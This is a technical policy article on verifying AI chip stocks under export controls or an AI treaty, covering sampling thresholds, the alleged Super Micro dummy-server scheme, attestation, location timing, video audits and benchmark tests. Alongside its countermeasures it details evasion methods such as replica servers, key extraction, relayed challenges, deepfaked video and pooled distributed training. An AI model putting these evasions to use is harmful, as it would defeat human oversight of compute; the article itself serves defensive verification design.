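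The comparison also shows why M should be an absolute amount. Even a 0.1% tolerance on 20 million H100e would leave 20,000 H100e unaccounted for, enough to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. A percentage would also treat countries unequally. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Under the same percentage tolerance, the United States could hide about seven times as much compute as China.

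### Why M would need regular revision

The IAEA can use the same 8 kg figure for decades because plutonium does not become more potent, whereas a given amount of compute in effect does as training methods improve. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of a given ability fall to a third each year. On that trend, a result that took 10,000 H100s at the end of 2023 would take about 370 at the end of 2026. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving on its own.

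Faster chips are less of a problem if the verifier states M in H100 equivalents (H100e), since 4,000 H100e is 4,000 H100s or about 1,740 of Google's TPUv7s.

The obvious answer is to revise M regularly. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. That is fast for a treaty, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China, the initial members of the governing council, both approved it. The technical body would also need to know how much algorithms had improved, which it would learn partly by monitoring training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

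Baker's history is somewhat encouraging, because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments can close quickly once they have the will. A verifier could start with a large M and reduce it as inspections become cheaper.

But revision cannot keep up with unrestricted progress for long. The required sample grows roughly in proportion to the total stock divided by M. If each year the stock grows 2.6-fold and M falls to a third of its value, the number of chips to check rises almost eightfold. This is a strong practical argument for MIRI's controversial decision to restrict AI research as well as chips. An inspectorate could probably manage the slower growth that Rahman assumes under the treaty, but not today's rate of growth.

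### Compute has no critical mass

Half of M is still enough to train a somewhat weaker model, or the same model in twice the time, whereas half a critical mass does not make a weaker bomb. Any value of M is therefore somewhat arbitrary, and an owner who learns it could divert just less than that.

Staying just below M gains the owner little, because detection does not switch on at M. Suppose a sample gives a 95% chance of including at least one of 4,000 missing chips. It still has a 78% chance of including one if 2,000 are missing. Parshall uses a rule from inspection theory: a rational owner cheats only if the chance of being caught is less than

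gain / (gain + penalty).

At a 78% chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 3.5 times the penalty. A smaller diversion is less likely to be detected but is usually worth less.

The verifier can also set goals for how quickly to detect a diversion. The IAEA sets goals for both quantity and timeliness. It bases the timeliness goals partly on how long it would take to turn each material into bomb parts, which is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. For chips, the corresponding delay is the length of the training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 90 days on 33,000 H100s or two years on 4,000, so a verifier could aim to detect a diversion of 33,000 H100s within 90 days and one of 4,000 within two years.

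One schedule of inspections can meet both goals. MIRI's draft would have states update their chip registers at least every 90 days. Suppose inspectors check a new random sample at each update, large enough to have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip if 33,000 are missing. If only 4,000 are missing, each inspection has about a 31% chance of including one. The chance rises to 77% after four inspections and about 95% after eight. The eighth takes place just before the two-year run ends, so a verifier who wants time to intervene needs larger samples.

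### Training, reinforcement learning and inference

The conversion from FLOP to chips assumes a single large run with a clear beginning and end. Much of the work on a modern model comes after that run, in post-training. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model makes many attempts at a task and developers adjust it according to how well each attempt scored. Making the attempts is inference, so an owner could run them on chips declared for inference and update the model elsewhere.

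MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training and sets a stricter limit, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the treaty. By the conversion formula, four H100s would reach that limit in two years. Under MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, 16 H100s that nobody has to register would pass it in 73 days. Checking a chip inventory can therefore do little to enforce this limit.

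A missing H100 counts the same whatever it is computing. The distinction between training and inference matters when the verifier chooses H, and some dangers have no H. If the worry is that someone will run many copies of a dangerous model, the relevant quantity is the capacity available at any one time, so M would be a number of H100e calculated without T.

Even H100e is a less suitable unit in that case, because it measures only arithmetic speed. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same number of H100e could run considerably more agents than a year earlier.

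### Pooling across owners

An evader can spread the chips across several sites and use distributed training, in which each site trains a copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others over an ordinary internet connection. Rahman simulated runs in which each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100-megabit connection. In these simulations, two sites with 16 H100s each, costing $1.6 million in total, pass 10²⁴ FLOP within two years. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes 4,706 such sites and $3.8 billion, because the method is much less efficient at that scale.

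Parshall modified the same simulator, assumed connections ten times as fast, and estimated that 10²⁶ FLOP would take 298 sites, or 131 if their memory was unlimited. The 131 sites would hold about 2,100 H100s, 6% more than a single data centre would need on the same assumptions. The difference between 298 and 4,706 sites shows how uncertain such forecasts are. Rahman based the efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Still, counting on inefficiency to protect against pooling would be unwise.

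Owners could defeat a verifier who treated each of them separately by pooling diverted chips. Suppose M is 4,000 H100e and the verifier skips every owner with a smaller stock, since none of them could divert that much alone. A hundred small owners could then supply 40 chips each without risk of detection. The solution is to treat all owners' chips as one stock, as the IAEA now considers a state's nuclear activities as a whole, and to sample the same fraction from each owner. Splitting the diversion among owners then does not lower the chance of detection, as with the strata of a nuclear plant. If ten owners each divert 400 chips, the chance that all ten escape a sample designed for 95% detection of 4,000 is still 5%.

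Most of the checks would involve a few companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The remaining 29% is equivalent to nearly 6 million H100s, which is far too much to leave out of the checks.

Pooling can also happen without the owners' knowledge. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold. Every owner's inventory is still correct, so sampling the chips would not reveal the split. A verifier would have to add up each customer's use across all the companies to detect it.

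## Missing, diverted and dummy chips

Removing whole chips creates gross defects. These require the largest samples but should be the easiest to recognize, since an empty slot looks nothing like a working chip. But an owner can fill the slot with something else, and whether the inspector detects the substitution then depends on the check used.

### Four ways for a chip to be missing

In the simplest case, the inventory lists a chip, such as an H100 in slot 5 of a server, but the slot is empty. To detect this, an inspector needs only the list and permission to open the server.

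A chip that has moved elsewhere leaves the same gap, but it still exists and probably still works. The verifier can look for the chip as well as for the gap, for example by sending it an electronic query and checking whether it responds from another country. If the chip turns up in another building on the owner's list, the location entry is false but no compute has gone missing.

A replica is a non-working copy of a chip or server that carries a genuine label, so both the item count and the serial numbers match the declaration. It corresponds to a dummy fuel assembly in a spent fuel pond.

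Finally, an owner can show one chip at two sites. The owner declares two chips but has only one, and moves it to whichever site the inspectors are visiting. Every test of the chip itself succeeds because the chip is real.

Few checks rule out all four, because an inspector has to establish that a working accelerator is present, that it is the one on the list, and that it isn't standing in for another one elsewhere.

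### The Super Micro case

The main documented case of dummy AI hardware is a criminal prosecution in New York. In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced an indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors allege that the three conspired to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China without a licence.

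According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final customer and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At 2025 prices, $510 million would have bought roughly 16,000 H100s, or four times the number that could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. (The conversion is rough because the case also concerns newer and more expensive chips.)

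Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. They allegedly prepared the dummies for an August 2025 audit by the manufacturer's compliance team and reused some of them when the US Department of Commerce later inspected the purchases. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the staging for the government inspection to December 2025 and adds that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer.

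Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence Sun in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The trial will start in March 2027 instead of November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

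The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes a new indictment that prosecutors unsealed on 8 December 2026. The indictment adds a fourth person, Shuwei Shao, who allegedly coordinated shipments for the company Megaspeed and for customers in China. Shao and Chang are fugitives. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Sun's guilty plea does not prove the charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao, which remain allegations.

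If the allegations are true, an inspector in a warehouse full of replicas would almost certainly pick one, so the selection probability is close to 100% even for a sample of one. The detection probability then roughly equals the identification probability. That is close to zero for an inspector who compares the number on a label with the number on a list, because the replica carries the right number. Checking more labels would not help. The alleged conspirators also expected the replicas to satisfy the manufacturer's own staff, who presumably knew what their servers looked like, so a careful look at the outside of a server may not be enough either.

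### Counting and reading serial numbers

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examined checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to find out whether exported chips stay where they should. They rated each check that concerns location as follows:

| Check | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Low | Not invasive |
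| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only for setup |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location from signal delay | High | Not invasive |

On-site inspection ranges from reading labels to testing a running chip, and it deserves its high rating only if inspectors do more than read labels. In the basic version, they count the chips and compare the serial numbers of a random sample with those the owner reported. This shows that the building contains the right number of objects with the right labels, but not that the objects are accelerators. It reveals an empty slot, including one left by a chip that was moved and not replaced.

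Inspectors also need a good list to compare with what they find. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, holds licence applications and export filings, but these cover past shipments and don't show what is in a building today. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, and only data centres in a special programme for approved foreign users must keep them and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald note that a visit can help even without a list, because an inspector can see that a building is too small to hold the number of chips that ought to be there.

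On-site inspections take a lot of labour, and BIS has a small budget for the number of chips it oversees. The US administration has requested $450 million for the whole agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not close the gap even if Congress granted it. They would therefore reserve inspections for high-risk exports and let accredited private auditors do some of them, although no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

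Checking documents is cheaper but gives weaker evidence. An auditor picks chips at random and traces each one through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records. This can show that an exporter did not sell directly to a forbidden customer, but documents can be forged. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that false records named the Southeast Asian company as the final user.

### Opening a server and switching it on

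After the Super Micro indictment, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, examine labels for tampering, and check every company representative's credentials against names submitted beforehand. They include the credential check because one defendant allegedly attended an inspection under a false identity.

An inspector can detect a crude replica by opening the case, since an empty shell has no circuit boards. A better replica might contain old or broken boards, so the inspector has to switch the server on and run a program that needs an accelerator. If the server completes the program at the expected speed, it contains real computing hardware, but this may be the wrong hardware, such as a chip of the same model that belongs on another line of the inventory.

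The main drawback of opening a server in a working data centre is that it interrupts the server's work for its users. The owner may also worry about what a stranger could see or touch. In a warehouse there is no work to interrupt, but there may be no suitable power supply. By Parshall's figures for a small site, a busy server with eight H100s draws about 13 kW including cooling, several times what an ordinary wall socket can deliver. Inspectors could choose a few boxes at random and take them to a room equipped for testing. Since a replica fails the test almost every time, a few boxes would be enough to detect the problem in a warehouse where most contain replicas.

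### Attestation with a fresh challenge

Attestation lets a verifier check which chip is running as well as whether it works. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that differs from chip to chip. The manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to produce one. The check has four steps:

1. The inspector generates a long random number, called a challenge, that nobody has used before.
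2. The chip combines the challenge with a description of its firmware (its built-in software) and signs the result with its secret key.
3. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key for that serial number.
4. The inspector compares the serial number and firmware with the owner's declaration.

Each challenge must be new, because an owner could otherwise record a chip's signature, send the chip abroad and replay the signature to the next inspector. A 256-bit challenge has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a stock of old signatures is useless.

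A valid signature proves that something with access to the chip's key produced it after the inspector issued the challenge. A label is much weaker evidence because anyone can copy the number on it. A replica without a key fails the check, and so does a working chip that belongs on another line of the inventory. The check takes little time on a running server and can be done without touching the owner's data or programs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening large numbers of chips by serial number and confirming the results with attestation of powered-on chips.

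The signature doesn't prove that the chip is in the slot the inspector is looking at. A dummy with a network connection could forward the challenge to the real chip in another country and pass the signature back. An inspector can prevent this by cutting the server's outside connections during the test, or limit it by timing the response.

A harder problem is that the owner holds the chip, can work on it in private for years with good laboratory equipment, and may extract its key. An ordinary computer could then produce valid signatures for the chip while the chip does secret work elsewhere. Every chip has its own key, so diverting 4,000 chips this way would require extracting 4,000 keys, which may cost more than the chips are worth. But a design flaw that let software read the keys would remove most of that cost and make every chip with that flaw suspect at once.

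Inspectors can guard against key extraction by physically examining some of the chips. They can take a chip out of its server, look at it under a microscope or with X-rays for cuts, drill holes and replaced parts, and compare it with a reference chip known to be genuine. If the owner extracted the key and the real chip is abroad, they find either an empty slot or an object that doesn't match the reference. If the owner put the chip back after extracting the key, they look for the damage. This takes specialist time and puts an expensive chip at some risk, so it suits a small sample, with attestation covering the rest.

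The manufacturer knows which keys are genuine, but under a treaty between states, a government with power over the manufacturer might have it create spare ones. Foreign inspectors would therefore want a record of the keys that nobody could secretly add to later, much like the published fingerprint of TSMC's records that Çankaya proposes.

### Calling chips in at short notice

A verifier can check some chips without visiting them by issuing a return request. BIS or an auditor picks serial numbers at random from a central registry, and the owner must ship those chips within a short time, such as 24 to 48 hours, to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there check the chips and send them back. If any chips don't arrive, arrive late or show signs of tampering, an investigation or a visit follows.

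Having owners send chips to the verifier works well against replicas because the verifier's staff can switch a chip on, send it a challenge and examine it for tampering, away from the owner's staff and network. Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners may send a replica with the right identifiers or a different chip with a swapped serial number, so the verifier's staff would need training to recognize both.

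Choosing chips at random matters more here than the number of requests, because an owner who has diverted some chips can't know which ones to keep ready. If the owner has diverted 100 of 1,000 chips, 30 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip, by the usual formula. One request is enough if all 1,000 are gone.

A chip that arrives within the 48-hour deadline may not have been in the country when the request came. The flight from southern China to Singapore takes four hours, so a smuggler with good connections might bring back a single chip in time. The smuggler would have to get a chip across a border again, at short notice, each time the verifier picked a missing one. Avellar and Grunewald say that the tight deadline helps to confirm that the chip was in the country. They also suggest requiring an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it harder to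 send the chip from an unauthorized place. The courier's record of where it collected the parcel is probably better evidence than the deadline.

The owner loses the use of the chip for a few days, which Avellar and Grunewald consider a small burden because data centres already replace failed chips and BIS could lend replacements from a reserve. The chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the owner's models and data should not travel with it. The verifier needs the registry, secure storage and trained staff at each post. To limit the cost, the scheme could begin in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

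The method suits individual exports better than a large country's stock. A party to a treaty is unlikely to send chips to another state's embassy, but it might accept a laboratory that both sides run.

### Timing a chip's replies

Delay-based location checks combine attestation with a clock. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back after a time t, the chip's distance d from the landmark can be at most

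d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways.

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km, which rules out Hainan island in southern China, about 2,000 km away. In practice the chip is much closer than this limit, because light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A chip at the end of an 800 km cable takes at least 8 milliseconds to reply, so even its fastest reply shows only that it is within 1,200 km. A dense network of landmarks therefore locates chips much more precisely than a few distant ones.

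Avellar and Grunewald describe two ways an owner can distort the measurement. The owner can slow the reply by sending it along a roundabout route, which makes the chip seem farther away and hides its location but can't make a distant chip seem close. The owner can also speed up the reply with private, unusually direct cables, which could deceive a verifier who assumed the delays of the ordinary internet. Such cables can't make the formula wrong, because it already allows for a perfect cable, but that allowance widens the circle on the map.

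Two other attacks defeat the formula. Someone who takes control of a landmark server can report any delay. An owner who has extracted a chip's key can put a small computer near the landmark to answer as if it were the chip. Avellar and Grunewald would register each chip at a specific location and put many landmarks near places with a high risk of diversion. This makes it harder for an attacker to rely on one compromised landmark, but only a physical check deals with an extracted key.

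The check costs little. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. Spread over a million chips, the higher annual figure is $12.50 per chip. The check is also the least intrusive of the strong checks, because nobody enters the building and the owner reveals only the chip's identity and rough location.

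However, the method leaves a large gap during shipping and storage, because a chip can reply only after someone has installed it, switched it on and connected it. The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case stood in for servers that were supposedly in storage, and nobody would have expected boxed servers to reply. A deadline for the first reply, perhaps 60 days after delivery, would help, because a buyer with thousands of chips that hadn't replied would then have to explain why or show them to an inspector.

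The method is also much better at identifying a chip's country than its building. If an owner moves chips from a declared data centre to a secret one 30 km away, the reply takes only 0.2 milliseconds longer over a direct link, which ordinary variations in network traffic can easily hide. Export controls mostly depend on which country a chip is in, and delay can often establish that. A treaty verifier who needs to know whether a chip is in its declared slot would have to put a landmark inside the data centre or send an inspector.

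### Cameras and directed video

Auditors can inspect a data centre by video instead of travelling to it. They can watch through fixed cameras over a secure connection, as the IAEA does with cameras in tamper-indicating housings. In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the data centre and follows the auditor's instructions, such as to go to a certain rack, open a server or show the serial numbers of a random sample.

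Avellar and Grunewald treat real-time deepfakes as a significant threat, since software could replace the view of an empty room with synthetic footage. Their safeguards include a video stream that the auditor controls, a cryptographic identity stored in the camera's hardware, and cameras positioned to film one another. Auditors can also give unpredictable instructions, such as asking someone to hold up a code the auditor has just made up. A laser scanner could monitor the boundary around the equipment, so that a cheat would have to deceive two different kinds of sensor. As generated video improves, the hardware safeguards probably deserve more trust than the unpredictable instructions, because a good enough generator could follow an instruction as quickly as a person.

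Even genuine video shows only what an object looks like, so a replica that passes a label check in person also passes it on camera. To detect the replica during a walkthrough, the auditor can have the owner's employees open the server, switch it on and run an attestation challenge, but must rely on them to carry out these steps properly.

Fixed cameras keep recording between inspections, so they can show a truck leaving with servers that the list still places in the building. In the Super Micro case, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies. An inspector who saw only the finished warehouse would have missed this. But continuous recording is intrusive, and owners who rent out their machines may not want an outsider to see who comes and goes. Aiming the cameras only at doors and loading bays would reveal less while still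 showing most removals.

### Borrowed chips and simultaneous inspection

None of these checks reliably exposes borrowing when applied at one site on one day. Suppose an owner lists 1,000 chips at each of two data centres in the same city but has only 1,500 in total. Inspectors visit the first site on Monday and find 1,000 working chips. Overnight, the owner trucks 500 of them to the second site, where the inspectors find 1,000 on Tuesday.

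Nuclear inspectors prevent borrowing by inspecting the facilities at the same time, or so soon after one another that nothing can be moved between them. If teams inspect both data centres on Monday, 500 of the 2,000 lines will have no matching chip. If the inspectors check 11 lines chosen at random across the two sites, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 500.

A large cloud company may have dozens of sites, and few inspectorates could send a team to each on the same morning. Two alternatives require fewer people. Inspectors can put tamper-evident seals on the servers they have checked and keep the seals on until they have visited every site, so that nobody can move a server without breaking a seal. Or they can send electronic challenges to a random sample at all the sites within the same few minutes and visit only some of the sites in person. The challenges should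 go through equipment that the verifier controls, or one site could forward them to another.

Attestation also makes borrowing harder, even when inspectors visit the sites on different days. Each chip has its own key, so a chip from the first site can't produce the signature that the list requires at the second. The owner would have to copy or extract keys as well as move hardware. Inspectors who only count chips or check that they work don't have this protection.

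Simultaneous inspection does not detect a chip that the owner brings back from a secret site for the inspection. The chip has the right key and is in the right slot, and the secret site is not on the inspectors' list. Short notice is a better defence. If inspectors arrive two hours after announcing a visit, the owner can retrieve only chips that are less than two hours away, and must stop the secret work to do so. The delay between announcement and entry therefore matters as much as the sample size, and an inspection agreement should specify it.

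### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are moving from proposals into products and legislation. Developers have built a rudimentary delay-based system for H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own. Nvidia's system estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

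On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the software can track processors for US government audits. The requirement covers an important group of buyers but not all owners, and software can report only on chips that are running.

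The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced chips that leave the United States. The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The existence of a prototype supports Foster's account as far as the basic technique is concerned, but it is little evidence of how well the technique would withstand a determined smuggler.

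In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. It was not yet law on 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the export-control measures.

The law's effect would depend largely on how the Commerce Department applied it. As drafted, the bill allows a chip's location to be tracked through facility inspections, location signals from the chip, or company attestations. An "attestation" here is a company's own statement, with no cryptographic signature from a chip. If the department accepted such statements without further checks, a smuggler who already had false purchase records could meet the requirement with one more false document.

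## Substituted and misdeclared chip models

A slot can hold a working accelerator that is not the declared model. Nvidia's H20, for example, is a cut-down H100 designed for sale in China. It fits into the same kind of eight-chip server and runs the same programs, but does only 15% as much arithmetic per second. An owner who has declared H100s could install H20s in their place and send the H100s somewhere else. An owner could also declare H100s as H20s and secretly use the extra computing power, without moving any chips.

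The first trick is a typical partial defect, and inspectors who discover it still have to find the H100s. With the second, the hidden compute is in front of the inspectors, but the owner can slow it down during a test.

### The same swap on four scales

As with the H200's extra memory, γ depends on what the verifier measures. The scales can diverge widely, as four Nvidia models show:

| Chip | Peak 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips | Maximum power |
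|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 400 W |
| H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| B200 | 2,250 | 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 1,000 W |

The figures in the H100 and H200 rows come from Nvidia's H100 datasheet and H200 page. The H20 figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and the B200 figures from Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*.

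Manufacturers often advertise the peak arithmetic speed a chip reaches when it skips zeros, which is double its dense speed. Alpha One Index lists the B200 at the doubled speed of 4,500 but the H100 at its dense speed of 989. Comparing those two entries would suggest that replacing a B200 with an H100 removes 78% of the peak speed, when the true share is 56%.

The next table gives the defect fraction γ for six false declarations. A minus sign means that a share of the declared amount is missing, and a plus sign means that there is an undeclared surplus.

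| On the list | In the slot | Arithmetic | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | H20 | −0.85 | +0.20 | +0.19 | 0 |
| B200 | H100 | −0.56 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| H200 | H100 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.30 | 0 |
| H20 | H100 | +5.7 | −0.17 | −0.16 | 0 |
| H100 | B200 | +1.3 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| H100 | H200 | 0 | +0.76 | +0.43 | 0 |

An H20 installed in place of a declared H100 is close to a gross defect in arithmetic performance, but it has more memory than the owner declared. This swap would matter a lot to a verifier concerned about large training runs. It might matter much less to one concerned about mass deployment, because memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* reports that the H200 serves models noticeably faster than the H100 when bandwidth is the limit, although both have the same peak arithmetic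 performance.

A swap can also affect only the link between chips. The A800, an earlier chip that Nvidia sold in China, was essentially an A100 with its link cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives the 400 GB/s figure for the A800 and the full 900 GB/s for the H20. For an A800 listed as an A100, γ is 0.33 for the link and zero for the other three measures. Slow links matter when many chips train one model together, but hardly at all when each chip works alone.

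For M = 4,000 H100e, an owner would have to replace about 4,700 H100s with H20s, or remove 4,000 H100s and leave the slots empty. In a stock listed as H20s, disguise has an even larger advantage over removal than with A100s, because about 4,700 H100s disguised as H20s hide as much computing capacity as 26,700 removed H20s would supply.

An owner can also substitute only some of the chips in a server. If the list has one line per server and the owner replaces two of a server's eight H100s with H20s, γ is 0.21 for arithmetic, but an inspector who counts the chips still finds eight. A test that gives every chip an equal share of the work exposes the swap, because the job has to wait for the H20s and takes almost seven times as long as it would on eight H100s. An inspector can also test each chip separately.

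### What the owner's software reports

The quickest check is to run a command that lists a server's accelerators with their model names and memory sizes. The output passes through software that the owner controls, so the owner can change it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with full control of a server can also reset, forge or suppress its GPUs' activity counters.

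People have faked GPUs on a large scale for money. The company io.net rents out other people's computing capacity and planned to reward these suppliers with a cryptocurrency. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports a claim by Ahmad Shadid, the chief executive at the time, that people tried to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs to the io.net network in April 2024. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* adds that some people were reportedly selling virtual GPUs for this purpose. These suppliers were overstating what they had, but the same kind of software could make a strong chip look weak.

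io.net's remedy was to make devices solve puzzles that show whether they perform at the level the supplier claims, according to its *Proof of Work* page. Attestation with the chip's secret key is another remedy, as long as the owner has not extracted the key.

### Timing a calculation

A timed benchmark works because a chip cannot exceed its peak speed. As in attestation, the verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip uses this number to generate two large square matrices, multiplies them, and returns the result or a short digest of it, while the verifier times the reply.

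Multiplying two matrices with N rows and columns takes about 2N³ operations. For N = 32,768, that is 7 × 10¹³ operations, which take at least

- 0.03 seconds on a B200,
- 0.07 seconds on an H100,
- 0.48 seconds on an H20.

A verifier can make network delays irrelevant by requiring a chain of a thousand multiplications in which each result determines the next pair of matrices. At peak speed, an H100 would finish the chain in 71 seconds and an H20 in almost eight minutes. No chip sustains its peak speed, but the difference is large enough to allow for that.

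Checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing it. To check that C is the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, allowing for rounding. For N × N matrices, this takes a number of operations proportional to N² instead of N³. A wrong answer passes each round at most half the time, so its chance of passing all five rounds that Monfared and colleagues used is at most 1 in 32.

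Monfared and colleagues ran puzzles built from multiplications of this size on an H100. The chip took longer to solve them when it was also running a language model, and larger language models slowed it further. An inspector should therefore stop other work on the chip before the test, or a correctly declared H100 could be mistaken for a weaker chip. The experiments did not compare different chip models or measure how often a threshold would misclassify a chip.

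The benchmark also has to measure the property the verifier cares about. Wccftech reports that the H20 has 41% fewer cores than the largest H100 configuration but scored only 28% lower in one synthetic test. Its peak performance in the matrix arithmetic used for AI is 85% lower. A verifier who chose the wrong test could mistake a nearly gross defect for a mild one.

Owners can also cheat on a benchmark by splitting the work among several chips. Seven H20s together have slightly more peak arithmetic throughput than one H100, so an owner might divide each multiplication among them to pass off one H20 as an H100. Testing every chip on the site at the same time, with outside connections cut as for attestation, prevents this because no spare chips are available.

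None of this stops an owner from slowing down an H100 that is on the list as an H20.

### Filling the memory

Memory size can distinguish some models that can't be told apart by arithmetic performance. For example, an H200 can hold 120 GB of data, but an H100 cannot. Other models have the same or similar amounts of memory. The nine Nvidia models tested in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) include an A100 and an H100 that both have 80 GB. The same study lists a 94 GB version of the H100, which is hard to distinguish by memory size from a 96 GB H20.

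Software can report any memory size, so a verifier has to fill the memory to check it. Monfared and colleagues put 60 GB of random data, which can't be compressed, on an H100. At unpredictable times, they requested a calculation that had to read from scattered places in the data. They took 550 measurements, with the data either in the chip's own memory or in the server's main memory. Replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the chip had to fetch the data from the server, and the two sets of times did not overlap.

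A 40 GB A100 would fail this test, but an 80 GB one would pass. The verifier would have to load well over 80 GB to confirm an H200. Like the speed test, this test shows only a minimum, in this case of memory, so an H200 declared as an H100 could pass with 61 GB unused.

Altered boards are another reason to fill the memory. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's L40, have memory chips soldered onto the circuit board around the processor, and a skilled workshop could replace them with higher-capacity ones. Doubling the memory gives a γ of 1 for memory and 0 for arithmetic, so a speed test alone would not detect the change. Replacing the memory on an H100 would be much harder because it is inside the same package as the processor.

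### Power under load

A power meter installed by the verifier does not depend on the owner's software. The four models' maximum power ratings suggest that a meter could distinguish an H20 from an H100 and an H100 from a B200, but not an H100 from an H200. Nvidia also lets owners set the H100's power limit below its 700 W maximum.

A chip's power draw depends as much on the program it runs as on its model. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, kept an RTX 5090 gaming card fully busy for six hours, according to its own utilization counter. It drew a median of 384 W, although Nvidia rates it at 575 W. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports that external power traces can be used to distinguish training, inference and other work on an H200 with 97% accuracy. One model therefore has several recognizable power patterns,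 so a verifier has to compare chips while they run the same program.

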